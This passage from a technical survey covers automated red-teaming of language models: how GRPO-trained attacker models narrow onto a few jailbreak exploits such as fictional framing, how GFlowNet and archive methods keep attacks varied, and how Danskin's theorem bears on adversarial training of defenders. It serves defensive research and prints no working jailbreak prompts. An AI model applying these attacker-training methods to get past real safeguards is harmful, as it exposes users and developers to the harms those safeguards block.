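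Common exploits gain ground even without this sampling noise. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse exact gradient ascent on the expected reward, for a model with a separate adjustable score for each outcome. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the two exploits, and $a_A$ and $a_B$ are their rewards minus the current average reward, then

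$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_A}{p_B}=p_A a_A-p_B a_B.$$

When the rewards are equal, $a_A=a_B$, and the exploit with the higher probability gets the larger update only because it is more common. That update raises its probability, which makes the next update larger.

The effect can be large. Suppose the attacker has only three options: exploit A, exploit B and one kind of failure. If we solve the equations with the starting probabilities above, the ratio of A to B grows from 100 to about 3,000 by the time the attacker succeeds 99% of the time. B's probability falls from 0.1% to 0.03%, whereas the ideal penalized solution would raise it to about 1%. This calculation leaves out the KL penalty, which pulls the ratio back towards 100, though only slowly if its weight is small. It also leaves out the shared parameters of real language models, which may let practice with one exploit improve related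 ones.

Chance can decide which exploit dominates. In a simulation by Lochab and colleagues, the model started with equal probabilities for three correct outputs. GRPO still concentrated on one of them, whichever happened to be overrepresented in the samples. Once an output's probability falls well below $1/K$, it seldom appears in a group of $K$ samples, so it is unlikely to recover.

### Diversity loss in AdvGRPO

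*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) is an early report of this problem in attackers trained with GRPO. Its method, AdvGRPO, trains an attacker and a defender alternately. The attackers became highly successful but settled on a narrow set of framings, mostly fictional ones. The researchers suggest that this may explain why their defender remained weak against some unfamiliar jailbreaks.

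They tried to fix the problem by keeping the attacker's choice of tokens less predictable. In a controlled comparison, they trained three 14-billion-parameter attackers for 200 steps against GPT-4.1, a commercial model that did not change. The attacker with no countermeasure succeeded on 83.9% of attempts. Its diversity score, the average distance between vector representations of prompts for the same request, was 0.30. A bonus for unpredictable tokens raised the score to 0.34 but cut success to 73.4%. Another method, which rebalances the updates that raise and lower unpredictability, left both figures almost the same as with no countermeasure.

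When the researchers read the prompts, they found that the bonus mostly varied the surface setting of the same approach. Unpredictable wording therefore does not guarantee a variety of exploits. The comparison did not include an untrained attacker, so it does not show how much training had reduced diversity. The KL weight of 0.1 was evidently too low to prevent narrowing here.

### Diversity over twelve rounds of training

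Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the loss of attacker diversity relative to a starting point. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was Phi-4-mini, both open models. The attacker wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 training requests, and its only reward was the judge's decision on whether the attack succeeded. The KL weight was 0.005. Each round had two attacker updates, followed by one defender update that trained the defender to prefer refusals to its earlier harmful answers.

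To measure diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight prompts for each of 26 other requests. An embedding model turned each prompt into a vector that represents its content. Let $d_x(u)$ be the average cosine distance between the vectors for request $x$ after $u$ attacker updates. Cosine distance is small when two vectors point in similar directions. The measure, attack diversity retention, is

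$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_x d_x(u)}{\sum_x d_x(0)}.$$

A value of 1 means that prompts for the same request are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means that they are a quarter less spread out. Tava measured success against the original, untrained defender so that changes in the defender would not affect the results. The table shows three runs with different random seeds.

| | Diversity retained, runs 1 / 2 / 3 | First-attempt success, runs 1 / 2 / 3 |
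|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 / 1 / 1 | 4% / 0% / 0% |
| Round 4 | 1.08 / 0.84 / 0.79 | 42% / 4% / 35% |
| Round 8 | 0.67 / 0.77 / 0.79 | 92% / 38% / 58% |
| Round 12 | 0.63 / 0.61 / 0.63 | 85% / 58% / 77% |

By round 12, all three attackers had lost 37% to 39% of their initial diversity, while their success had risen greatly. Diversity increased at first in two runs, reaching 1.66 in one after two updates, and sometimes recovered between later measurements. After the last update, every attacker succeeded on all 26 requests within eight attempts. A developer who tracked only that success rate would have seen steady improvement and missed the loss of diversity.

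An automatic classifier sorted the successful training attacks into seven broad families. Hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment, grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. But at the last update, its share was 79% in one run and 32% in another. The runs used the same models and settings, so chance probably strongly influenced which exploits came to dominate, as in the simulation by Lochab and colleagues.

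Part of the measured decline in diversity may be due to length. By the end, the attacks were 1.2 to 2.1 times as long as at the start, and longer texts tended to have more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared pairs of prompts within similar length ranges, the final diversity values rose to between 0.68 and 0.72. These estimates are rough, because in two of the runs almost all the late prompts fell in the longest range. Tava also stopped training early after seeing diversity estimates below 0.75 in every run, which may make the decline look more certain than it was.

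### Changing defenders, frozen defenders and smaller updates

The defender may be causing the narrowing. As it learns to refuse more attacks, fewer remain that work, and the attacker has to concentrate on those. Tava tested this in a second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026). One attacker trained against a changing defender as before, another against a frozen one, and a third against a changing defender but with half the learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each update. An iteration in this study is one attacker update, so 24 iterations correspond to the earlier 12 rounds.

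| | Changing defender | Frozen defender | Halved learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retained, iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Successful attacks, iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Diversity retained, iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Successful attacks, iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker facing a frozen defender narrowed earliest, so narrowing does not require a changing defender. Updating the defender seems to have delayed narrowing without preventing it, and the two attackers had almost the same diversity by iteration 24. There is little direct evidence for the natural explanation that defender updates make the leading exploit less effective and give others a chance. New attacks that resembled earlier successes kept their advantage after the updates. However, each update was only about 12 optimization steps, and longer defender training could have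 a different effect.

At iteration 12, the attacker with the halved learning rate had kept nearly all its diversity, but it had also learned much less, which makes the lower rate look much better than it was. At iterations where 50% to 60% of attacks succeeded, average diversity was 0.71 with the halved rate, compared with 0.87 against the changing defender and 0.64 against the frozen one. Each average includes at most four iterations.

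Successful attacks were less varied than the full pool from the first iteration. The average distance between successes was 70% to 93% of the average distance between all valid attacks for the same requests. Successes were also less varied than the pool at all 72 updates in the three runs of the earlier study. An attacker that stopped writing failures and changed nothing else would therefore become less diverse. In those three runs, successes at the start were 73% to 87% as spread out as the full pool, but the attackers ended at 61% to 63%. Writing fewer failures could explain part of the decline but probably not all of it, although the early ratios come from few successes.

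The attackers also converged on a single opening. The most common four-word opening accounted for 7% to 16% of the attacks on the changing defender between iterations 7 and 11, and for 83% to 88% by iterations 21 to 24. The final shares were 80% to 92% with the frozen defender and 62% to 77% with the halved learning rate. Prompts for different requests became more alike too, which suggests that the attackers were applying one pattern to every request.

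The attackers abandoned alternatives that still worked. In the last six iterations against the changing defender, attacks with the common opening succeeded 62% of the time and all others 52% of the time. Across the three attackers, the common opening's advantage from iteration 7 onwards was between 5 and 16 percentage points. The KL penalty was too weak to offset even this modest difference. With a weight of 0.005, a lead of 5 points multiplies an exploit's odds by about 22,000 in the tilted distribution. This number is only a rough guide, because GRPO also rescales rewards within each group and 24 updates are unlikely to have reached the optimum. Training may also have caused part of the lead, because an attacker that practises one pattern may get better at using it.

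Tava's results are consistent with some exploits starting with a small advantage that a success-only reward amplifies. They do not prove this, because Tava did not measure whether each update made particular successful attacks more likely. In the three earlier runs, an attack family's share of the successes also poorly predicted its growth in the next iteration.

The comparison between attackers is even weaker, because each condition had only one run and all three shared a seed. The first two conditions were identical until the first defender update, yet their diversity already differed by 0.16 at iteration 2. The very low diversity for the frozen defender at iteration 12 is less likely to be due to chance, since four runs with changing defenders had diversity between 0.70 and 0.89 at that point.

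All the success rates depend on one judge, which may be biased towards certain kinds of attack, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. The diversity figures also depend on one embedding model. Adjusting for length raised diversity at iteration 24 to 0.68 with the changing defender, 0.57 with the frozen defender and 0.84 with the halved learning rate. Length may account for about half of the apparent loss of diversity with the halved learning rate.

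A separate measure of variety in wording, which compared the three-word sequences in different prompts for the same request, did not fall. It stayed within 4% of its starting value throughout, and that value was already close to the maximum because the prompts shared few such sequences even at the start. Prompts can share an opening and an overall approach while using mostly different words, so this result does not rule out narrowing. But the evidence for narrowing therefore depends on the embeddings, the openings and the automatic family labels. Changing the reward itself, for example by adding a term for variety, would test the cause more directly by showing whether diversity survives at the same level of success.

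## Attackers trained to cover many exploits

An attacker that maximizes reward can settle on one exploit, but one that samples prompts in proportion to their reward has to keep producing all the prompts that work. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, a method for training models to sample this way. The paper was motivated by drug discovery, where computer estimates of how well a molecule binds to a protein are unreliable, so it makes sense to test a varied batch of promising molecules instead of near-copies of the top scorer. Developers who collect attacks for adversarial training also have an unreliable judge, and their defender needs varied examples.

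### Sampling in proportion to reward

Give every prompt $p$ a positive reward $R(p)$. A GFlowNet aims for the distribution

$$\pi_\phi(p)=\frac{R(p)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_p R(p).$$

The normalizing constant $Z$ is infeasible to compute, because the sum runs over every possible prompt.

The name comes from an analogy with water flowing through a branching network of pipes. The water enters at a single source, and the amount that leaves at each end point equals the reward there, so the total flow is $Z$. A generator that chooses each branch in proportion to its flow reaches each end point with probability $R(p)/Z$. For text, the branches are the possible next tokens.

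Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, introduced the loss that most attackers of this kind use. It compares the probability of a whole prompt with its reward:

$$\mathcal{L}(p)=\big(\log Z_\phi+\log\pi_\phi(p)-\log R(p)\big)^2.$$

Here $Z_\phi$ is a single number learned along with the attacker. If the loss is zero for every prompt, then $\pi_\phi(p)=R(p)/Z_\phi$, and $Z_\phi$ must equal $Z$ because probabilities sum to 1.

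Suppose there are three prompts with rewards of 6, 3 and 1, so $Z=10$ and the targets are 60%, 30% and 10%. The attacker currently writes them 66%, 33% and 1% of the time. With $Z_\phi=10$, the third prompt has a loss of $(\log 0.1)^2\approx 5.3$, and an update on it raises its probability. But if $Z_\phi$ is wrongly set to 1, all three prompts look too rare, and the update raises the probability of whichever one the attacker sampled. These errors add noise but cancel on average when the samples come from the attacker. They may not cancel when the samples come from elsewhere.

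Developers often set $R(p)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(p)\,e^{r(p)/\beta}$, where $r(p)$ is the average judge score. The target is then the same tilted distribution as in KL-penalized reinforcement learning, so it keeps the reference model's bias towards common exploits. If the attacker trains only on its own current prompts, the average gradient also points in the same direction as the gradient of the reverse KL divergence.

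The trajectory-balance loss has the same minimum wherever the training prompts come from, as long as their source could produce every possible prompt. The attacker can therefore keep learning from a replay buffer, a store of prompts it wrote earlier. It can train on a rare successful prompt many times, even after it has almost stopped writing that prompt.

### Refitting on the collected successes

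*Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim et al., 2024) applied GFlowNets to attacks on language models. The attacker was a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, first trained to imitate 3,003 harmful prompts from public datasets. It writes the whole harmful prompt without a seed request, so variety in this line of research mixes different subjects with different ways of getting past a refusal.

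The method worked well against models with little safety training but poorly against better-protected ones. One difficulty was that the reward included each prompt's probability under a reference model. Two of the attacker's prompts had almost the same harm score, but their log-probabilities were −83 and −26. The target distribution therefore made one more than $10^{24}$ times as likely as the other, although both were grammatical and successful. Giving the reference model less weight would have let the attacker produce unnatural text that fools the classifier.

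Lee and colleagues solved this with a second training stage. They kept the prompts from GFlowNet training that passed a threshold for harm and a lenient one for naturalness. They then reset the attacker to its starting point and trained it by maximum likelihood, which raises the probability of the collected prompts. Every collected prompt counts equally, so the attacker no longer has to reproduce huge differences in reward. Success against Gemma-2b-it, a small safety-trained model, rose from 12% to 85%. The second stage took less than 5% of the training time.

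A reward-maximizing attacker succeeded more often than the refitted attacker against Gemma-2b-it, on 98% of attempts, but it wrote almost the same prompt every time. That prompt never worked on nine of ten other models, while the refitted attacker succeeded on 23% to 77% of attempts against the same ten models.

Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-2b-it to refuse 1,024 prompts from the refitted attacker, and another to refuse 1,024 prompts from the reward maximizer. The refitted attacker succeeded on 4% of attempts against the first copy and 81% against the second. They also tested an attacker that neither copy had trained on, an ordinary language model given five example attacks. It succeeded on 2% of attempts against the first copy and 17% against the second.

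Variety clearly helped here, but the comparison is extreme because a thousand near-copies of one prompt contain little more information than a single example. The broader set therefore had both more exploits and more distinct data. The copy trained on prompts from the GFlowNet without the second stage was no more robust, and the refitted attacker succeeded against it 88% of the time. Only 12% of those prompts had worked before training, so that copy was mostly trained on prompts it already refused.

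### Stable-GFlowNet

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, blame much of the remaining narrowing on errors in $Z_\phi$ and on noisy rewards. They remove the constant by comparing two prompts at a time:

$$\mathcal{L}(p_1,p_2)=\left(\log\frac{\pi_\phi(p_1)}{\pi_\phi(p_2)}-\log\frac{R(p_1)}{R(p_2)}\right)^2.$$

$Z$ is the same for both prompts, so it cancels. Let $f(p)=\log\pi_\phi(p)-\log R(p)$. The average loss over independent pairs is twice the variance of $f$. It is zero only when $f$ is constant, which makes $\pi_\phi$ proportional to $R$, so the target is unchanged. *Improved off-policy training of diffusion samplers* (2024) had already described a loss that minimizes the same kind of variance within a batch, and Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, had replaced the learned constant with a batch estimate when training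 language models.

Randomness in the responses can make two equally good prompts score slightly differently, so Stable-GFlowNet ignores pairs whose log rewards differ by less than a threshold, typically 0.5. This masking preserves the target distribution only if a chain of remaining comparisons connects every prompt to every other. The condition matters for coverage because two equally successful exploits are rarely compared directly, so their relative probabilities depend on comparing both with prompts that score higher or lower.

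The third change is to how the reward enforces fluency. Classifiers sometimes give gibberish a moderate harm score, which leads the attacker to produce it. Kwon and colleagues stop multiplying the reward by the reference probability and instead remove the reward from any prompt whose seven least likely tokens have too low an average log-probability. The reference model does not affect the reward for other prompts, so an unusual but fluent exploit is no longer at a disadvantage.

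To measure variety, they clustered the successful attacks among 1,024 prompts by embedding similarity and counted the clusters, which they call unique attacks. The table shows the effect of each change.

| Treatment of fluency | Loss | Unique attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | Learned constant | 14 |
| Reference probability | Pairwise | 20 |
| Least-likely-token filter | Learned constant | 67 |
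| Least-likely-token filter | Pairwise | 108 |
| Least-likely-token filter | Pairwise with masking | 121 |

With the original loss, the new fluency filter alone raised the count from 14 to 67, so changing the attacker's goal mattered at least as much as removing the constant. Without masking, the pairwise form has no advantage, since replacing the constant with a batch mean or median gave counts of 106 and 110. Masking adds little by comparison, and its effect on the count may be partly chance, because three runs of the complete method had a standard deviation of 13.

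In the main comparison, attacker and defender were both Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Attacker | Attack success | Unique attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard reward maximizer | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with a novelty bonus | 36.8% | 4 |
| GFlowNet with a learned constant | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

Stable-GFlowNet was still ahead under two other clustering algorithms, but by smaller factors, about 4.5 and 6. The attacks still worked when a different classifier judged them, so the attacker is less likely to have merely learned the quirks of one classifier.

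Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, tested Lee and colleagues' two-stage method on newer models, with attacks in English and Turkish. In the experiment that isolates the effect of training, success rose from 8% to 79% and the average similarity between prompts fell from 0.62 to 0.54, so variety increased along with success, unlike in Tava's reward-only attackers. Ozcam and colleagues still consider the similarity too high. Their English attacks remained highly successful against a larger version of the target, but the Turkish ones, which were more alike, became much less effective. They attribute the difference to diversity, but another possible explanation is that the larger model handles Turkish better. They did not train a defender on the attacks.

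### Novelty bonuses and archives

A simpler way to encourage variety is to add a novelty bonus to the reward. The attacker then maximizes $r(p)+\lambda\,n(p)$, where $n(p)$ is larger when a prompt differs from earlier ones in wording or embedding. The weight $\lambda$ is hard to choose, because the attacker can get the bonus with new but harmless prompts or with new wordings of an old exploit. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, an attacker with this bonus found no successful prompts against Gemma-2b-it. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, such an attacker had a low success rate and found only four unique attacks. Both groups were comparing the bonus with their own method, so better tuning might have improved these results.

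Quality-diversity methods instead keep an archive of attacks. Rainbow Teaming, the best-known example for language models, sets up a grid of topics and attack styles, and a language model fills it by varying stored prompts. The grid prevents one successful style from displacing all the others, but it covers only the topics and styles its designers thought of. Kwon and colleagues counted 33 unique attacks for Rainbow Teaming. Their figures for its success are inconsistent, with 66% in the main results but only 38 successes among 1,024 prompts in the clustering analysis.

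### Paraphrases, topics and causes

Even perfect proportional sampling would not treat exploits equally. The probability of an exploit $E$ is the sum over all its prompts,

$$\pi_\phi(E)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p\in E}R(p)=\frac{n_E\,\bar R_E}{Z},$$

where $n_E$ is the number of prompts that use it and $\bar R_E$ their average reward. If exploit A has a million paraphrases with a reward of 0.5 and exploit B has a thousand with a reward of 1, the attacker uses A 500 times as often, although B is more harmful. Raising the rewards to the tenth power would make the two about equally likely, but it would not help B if both had the same reward. Long prompts benefit most, because the number of possible wordings grows exponentially with length. Refitting by maximum likelihood has a similar bias, since an exploit with more collected paraphrases gets more weight.

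Bengio and colleagues encountered the same problem when generating molecules. A program can often build one molecule through many sequences of steps, and a method that treats each sequence as a separate object will produce that molecule too often. GFlowNets correct for this by merging sequences that end in the same molecule. The same correction could in principle work for exploits, but it would need a reliable way to recognize when two prompts use the same exploit.

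A large embedding distance between attacks does not show that they cover many kinds of harm. *Active Attacks* reports that GFlowNet attackers can score well on distance while staying within one category of harm, for example by asking in many ways where somebody lives. It proposes counting how often two prompts fall into different categories. Stable-GFlowNet's lead over the ordinary GFlowNet is smaller when measured by categories. It had more than seven times as many clusters, but its attacks covered seven categories compared with four. Jailbreak-R1 also covered seven, with only about 75 successes.

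Categories can also mislead, because they describe the subject of a request and not why the defender fails. One fictional framing might work in every category, which would look like full coverage even though it is a single exploit. Two requests on the same subject might also succeed for unrelated reasons. A more direct test is to fine-tune a copy of the defender to resist one group of attacks and see whether another group still works. If the second group stops working, the two probably share a cause, unless the copy now refuses more requests of every kind.

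Variety can also make an attacker weaker on average. When Bartoldson and colleagues kept more old prompts in the replay buffer, the average distance between attacks rose from 0.35 to 0.37 and success fell from 98.1% to 94.8%. Proportional sampling gives up some expected loss by design, as the entropy term did for image classifiers. If the defender can train on only a few prompts, each one that targets a mild exploit leaves one fewer for the worst exploit.

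### Coverage or more data

The best evidence that coverage helps the defender comes from experiments with training sets of equal size. The method in *Active Attacks* periodically fine-tunes the defender on the attacks found so far and restarts the attacker, so old exploits stop earning rewards. The researchers then trained fresh copies of four defenders on 1,024 prompts from each attacker. The table shows the average share of attacks that the copies blocked.

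| Training prompts | GFlowNet attacks | Active Attacks | PPO attacks with novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 11% | 18% |
| Reward maximizer | 63% | 45% | 83% |
| GFlowNet | 98% | 72% | 84% |
| Active Attacks | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99% |

The number of successful training prompts cannot explain the advantage of the last row, because about 97% of the GFlowNet prompts had worked against the original defenders, compared with 89% of those from Active Attacks. The last column is also useful because neither attacker wrote its prompts, though the results varied widely between runs. But the later rounds of Active Attacks select prompts that beat an already hardened defender, so its training set may be harder as well as broader.

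Kwon and colleagues found a similar asymmetry. Stable-GFlowNet succeeded on 22.5% of attempts against a defender trained on ordinary GFlowNet attacks, while ordinary GFlowNet succeeded on 0.03% against a defender trained on Stable-GFlowNet attacks. Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 3.0% of attempts against the GFlowNet-trained defender and 0.6% against the Stable-GFlowNet-trained one. When an attacker had too few successes, they copied prompts to keep the training sets at similar sizes, but this does not equalize the number of distinct examples. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed after the training, but that test does not measure whether the defenders had begun to refuse harmless requests.

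A cleaner experiment would sort one large pool of successful prompts by exploit, then train copies of the same defender on 1,000 distinct prompts from two, ten or fifty exploits. Prompt lengths and initial success rates would need to match across the sets, and every copy would need to train for the same number of steps. Each copy would then be tested on exploits left out of all the sets and against new attackers trained against that copy. The comparison would be between copies that refuse harmless requests equally often. Another copy would train on 10,000 prompts from two exploits. If it became as robust as the copy trained on fifty exploits, the benefit would come from the amount of data. If it stayed vulnerable while the fifty-exploit copy improved, coverage would be the better explanation.

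## What Danskin's theorem says and does not say

After an attacker finds the prompt with the highest loss, developers usually hold that prompt fixed and adjust the defender's parameters to lower the loss on it. This isn't obviously the right way to change the defender, because another prompt may become the worst one as soon as the parameters move. The usual justification is a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. The theorem justifies the practice when one prompt has a strictly higher loss than every other. When several prompts tie for the highest loss, a well-known corollary of the theorem is false, and training on one of them can raise the worst-case loss.

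### The theorem

Take a single seed request and leave it out of the notation, so that $\ell(\theta;p)$ is the loss of prompt $p$ and $\Phi(\theta)=\max_{p\in P}\ell(\theta;p)$ is the worst-case loss. Let $P^\star(\theta)$ be the set of maximizers. The theorem has two premises. The set $P$ must be nonempty and compact, which for a set of pixel changes means that it is bounded and includes its own boundary. The loss must also be differentiable in $\theta$ for every $p$, with a gradient that varies continuously in both $\theta$ and $p$. Then, for every direction $h$ in which the parameters could move,

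$$\Phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{p\in P^\star(\theta)}h^\top\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;p).$$

The left-hand side is the directional derivative, the rate at which $\Phi$ changes as the parameters start to move along $h$. It equals the largest of the rates at which the maximizers' losses change.

When $P$ is finite, this holds because a prompt whose loss is below the maximum stays below it after a small enough step, so only the prompts tied for the maximum matter. Among those, the prompt whose loss rises fastest, or falls most slowly, becomes the new worst case. When $P$ is infinite, compactness ensures that the maximizers for slightly different parameters stay close to maximizers for the current parameters. *Barycentric Weak Inner-Product Gromov-Wasserstein* (2026), a paper on a different optimization problem, states a more general version of the theorem that assumes this stability directly, so compactness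 is sufficient but not necessary.

If there is only one maximizer $p^\star$, the formula simplifies to

$$\nabla\Phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;p^\star).$$

When Danskin's theorem applies, a developer can compute the gradient of the worst-case loss by holding the worst prompt fixed, without working out how that prompt would change with $\theta$. For example, suppose $\theta$ is a number between −1 and 1, and the adversary chooses $\delta$ from the same range to maximize $\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$. The best choice is $\delta=\theta$, so the worst-case loss is $\theta^2/2$ and its derivative is $\theta$. Differentiating $\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$ with respect to $\theta$ while holding $\delta$ fixed gives $\delta$, which also equals $\theta$ at the adversary's best choice.

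### A false corollary

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion in a corollary. They state that if $h$ is the nonzero gradient of the loss at any maximizer, then $-h$ is a descent direction for the worst-case loss $\Phi$. A small enough step along $-h$ should then lower $\Phi$, even if other maximizers exist.

Their proof calculates the derivative along $h$ instead of $-h$. The maximum in Danskin's formula is at least as large as the term for the chosen maximizer, so $\Phi'(\theta;h)\ge h^\top h>0$. This correctly shows that $\Phi$ rises along $h$. If $\Phi$ had a gradient at $\theta$, it would have to fall in the opposite direction. But a maximum of several functions can have a kink where they tie, and it may rise in both directions from there. The derivative that matters is

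$$\Phi'(\theta;-h)=-\min_{p\in P^\star(\theta)}h^\top\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;p).$$

The directional derivative of the worst-case loss along $-h$ is negative only when $h$ has a positive inner product with the gradient at every maximizer. If the inner product is negative at even one maximizer, a small step along $-h$ increases the worst-case loss.

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, disproved the corollary with a counterexample. A particularly simple one comes from Cevher, in *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides by one of the paper's authors. The model has one parameter $\theta$, the adversary chooses $\delta$ between −1 and 1, and the loss is $\theta\delta$. Both premises of the theorem hold, and the worst-case loss is

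$$\max_{\delta\in[-1,1]}\theta\delta=|\theta|.$$

At $\theta=0$ every $\delta$ gives a loss of zero, so every $\delta$ is a maximizer. The gradient at $\delta=1$ is 1, so by the corollary, decreasing $\theta$ should lower the worst-case loss. But moving to $\theta=-0.1$ raises it to 0.1, and a smaller step also raises it.

This example disproves the corollary, but it is a special case because $\theta=0$ is already the best possible parameter. It does not show whether a step based on one maximizer can do harm when an improvement is possible.

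The same mistake has appeared outside adversarial training. *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (2021), on combining classifiers by vote, restates the corollary and treats a positive derivative along the gradient as proof that the function decreases in the opposite direction. It adds that its own problem does not meet the theorem's assumptions. The corollary would be true for a minimum, because lowering any one of several tied lowest values lowers the minimum, whereas a maximum falls only if all the tied highest values fall. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) studies an attacker who alters both inputs and model parameters to make a loss small, and proves that a nonzero gradient at any minimizing input gives a descent direction.

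### Two tied exploits

Suppose the defender has two parameters and two exploits, with losses

$$\ell_A=1+2\theta_1+\theta_2,\qquad \ell_B=1-\theta_1+\theta_2.$$

Both losses are 1 at the origin. The gradients are $(2,1)$ for A and $(-1,1)$ for B, and their inner product is −1. The table shows the effect of moving the parameters by −0.1 times each vector.

| Vector | Loss of A | Loss of B | Worst-case loss |
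|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of A, $(2,1)$ | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Gradient of B, $(-1,1)$ | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Combination, $(0,1)$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Training on either exploit alone increases the worst-case loss, which adversarial training is supposed to reduce. A lower learning rate does not help, since a step of any size $\eta$ on A raises B's loss to $1+\eta$. However, lowering $\theta_2$ reduces both losses.

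The vector $(0,1)$ is a convex combination of the two gradients, meaning a weighted average with non-negative weights that add up to 1. With weight $w$ on A's gradient, the average is $(3w-1,\,1)$, which is shortest at $w=1/3$, where it equals $(0,1)$.

Choosing the shortest convex combination of the gradients, $\gamma$, works in general when there are finitely many maximizers. Every maximizer's gradient $g$ satisfies $\gamma^\top g\ge\|\gamma\|^2$, because otherwise mixing a little of $g$ into $\gamma$ would produce a shorter vector. If $\gamma$ is nonzero, a small step along $-\gamma$ therefore lowers all the tied losses, and $-\gamma$ is the direction of steepest descent for steps of a given small length. If $\gamma$ is zero, no descent direction exists, because any step that lowers some of the tied losses to first order must leave another level or raise it. The same is true of $|\theta|$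 at 0, where the gradients run from −1 to 1 and the shortest combination is zero.

Ordinary training can still make progress over several steps, as long as the search keeps finding the current worst case. After a step on A, exploit B is the only maximizer. Two steps on B lower the worst-case loss from 1.1 to 0.9 and then to 0.7. Three steps along $-(0,1)$ reach the same parameters, with the loss falling to 0.9, 0.8 and then 0.7. If the attacker kept writing only A, each training step would instead raise B's loss by 0.1.

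*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a version of Danskin's theorem for losses that are convex in the parameters. For these losses, the gradient at any single maximizer is a subgradient of $\Phi$, the slope of a flat surface that touches $\Phi$ at the current parameters and never rises above it. A small enough step against a nonzero subgradient moves the parameters closer to every point with a lower worst-case loss, even if the step raises the worst-case loss. In the example, both losses are 0 at $(0,-1)$, and the step on A reduces the distance to that point from 1 to 0.92 while the worst-case loss rises to 1.1. Neural networks' losses are not convex in their parameters, so this guarantee does not apply to them.

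### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues built a training method on the shortest combination and named it Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). The method finds $M$ adversarial examples for each item in a batch and computes $M$ gradients of the batch's average loss, $g_1,\dots,g_M$. It then solves a small problem for the weights and takes a step of fixed length:

$$\alpha^\star=\arg\min_{\alpha}\Big\|\sum_{m}\alpha_m g_m\Big\|^2,\qquad \gamma=\sum_m\alpha^\star_m g_m,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\frac{\gamma}{\|\gamma\|},$$

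where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. There are only $M$ weights, so most of the additional computation goes into the $M$ attacks and gradients. The method also depends on the variety of those attacks. In the two-exploit example, if all $M$ attacks used exploit A, every gradient would be $(2,1)$ and the method would take the same harmful direction as ordinary training.

The evidence on images is mixed. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports that on CIFAR-10, DDi was more stable than standard PGD training and increased robustness faster early in training. The networks in this comparison had smooth activation functions and no batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values using statistics of the current batch. PGD training still did better on networks with batch normalization and ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive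 ones unchanged. Such networks were standard in image recognition, so DDi did not improve on common practice. Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that current theory cannot explain the result.

ReLUs break one of the theorem's premises because they have a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues argued that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. Liang and colleagues give a version for losses with kinks, in which the generalized gradients of the worst-case loss are the convex combinations of the loss's generalized gradients at all maximizers. This version needs a regularity condition that ReLU networks can violate, and it does not restore the corollary. PGD's random starting points may partly explain its success. Each time training revisits an image, the attack starts from a new point and may reach a different maximizer, so conflicting updates could average out over many steps.

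Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, tried DDi on text classifiers. They searched for three perturbations of each example's embeddings, taking three search steps for each. On a set of film reviews, the resulting classifier seemed far more robust than an ordinarily trained one, with accuracy of 61% rather than 20% under a word-substitution attack. But it was almost 100% confident in nearly every answer, so the attack had hardly any changes in probability to guide its search. Raina and colleagues then divided the classifier's raw scores by a constant to bring its confidence back to a normal range, and ran the attack on this rescaled copy. When they tested the original classifier on the examples this attack found, its accuracy fell to 23%.

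They traced the overconfidence to the fixed step length, not to the combination of gradients. A classifier with the same fixed step length but no adversarial training also looked robust, with 53% accuracy that fell to 21% after the correction. A better search did make DDi more robust, with corrected accuracy of 31% when it used five search steps instead of three. Increasing the number of perturbations from three to five, with five search steps each, gave 28%, but variation between runs could explain the difference. All these models classified text, so the experiments do not show that the gains on CIFAR-10 were illusory.

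### The premises for prompts

Text satisfies the compactness condition because a finite vocabulary and a length limit allow only finitely many prompts, and every finite set is compact. The maximum therefore always exists, and continuity in $p$ holds automatically. However, the allowed set must stay the same as the defender changes, as it does when a fixed classifier decides which prompts still express the original request.

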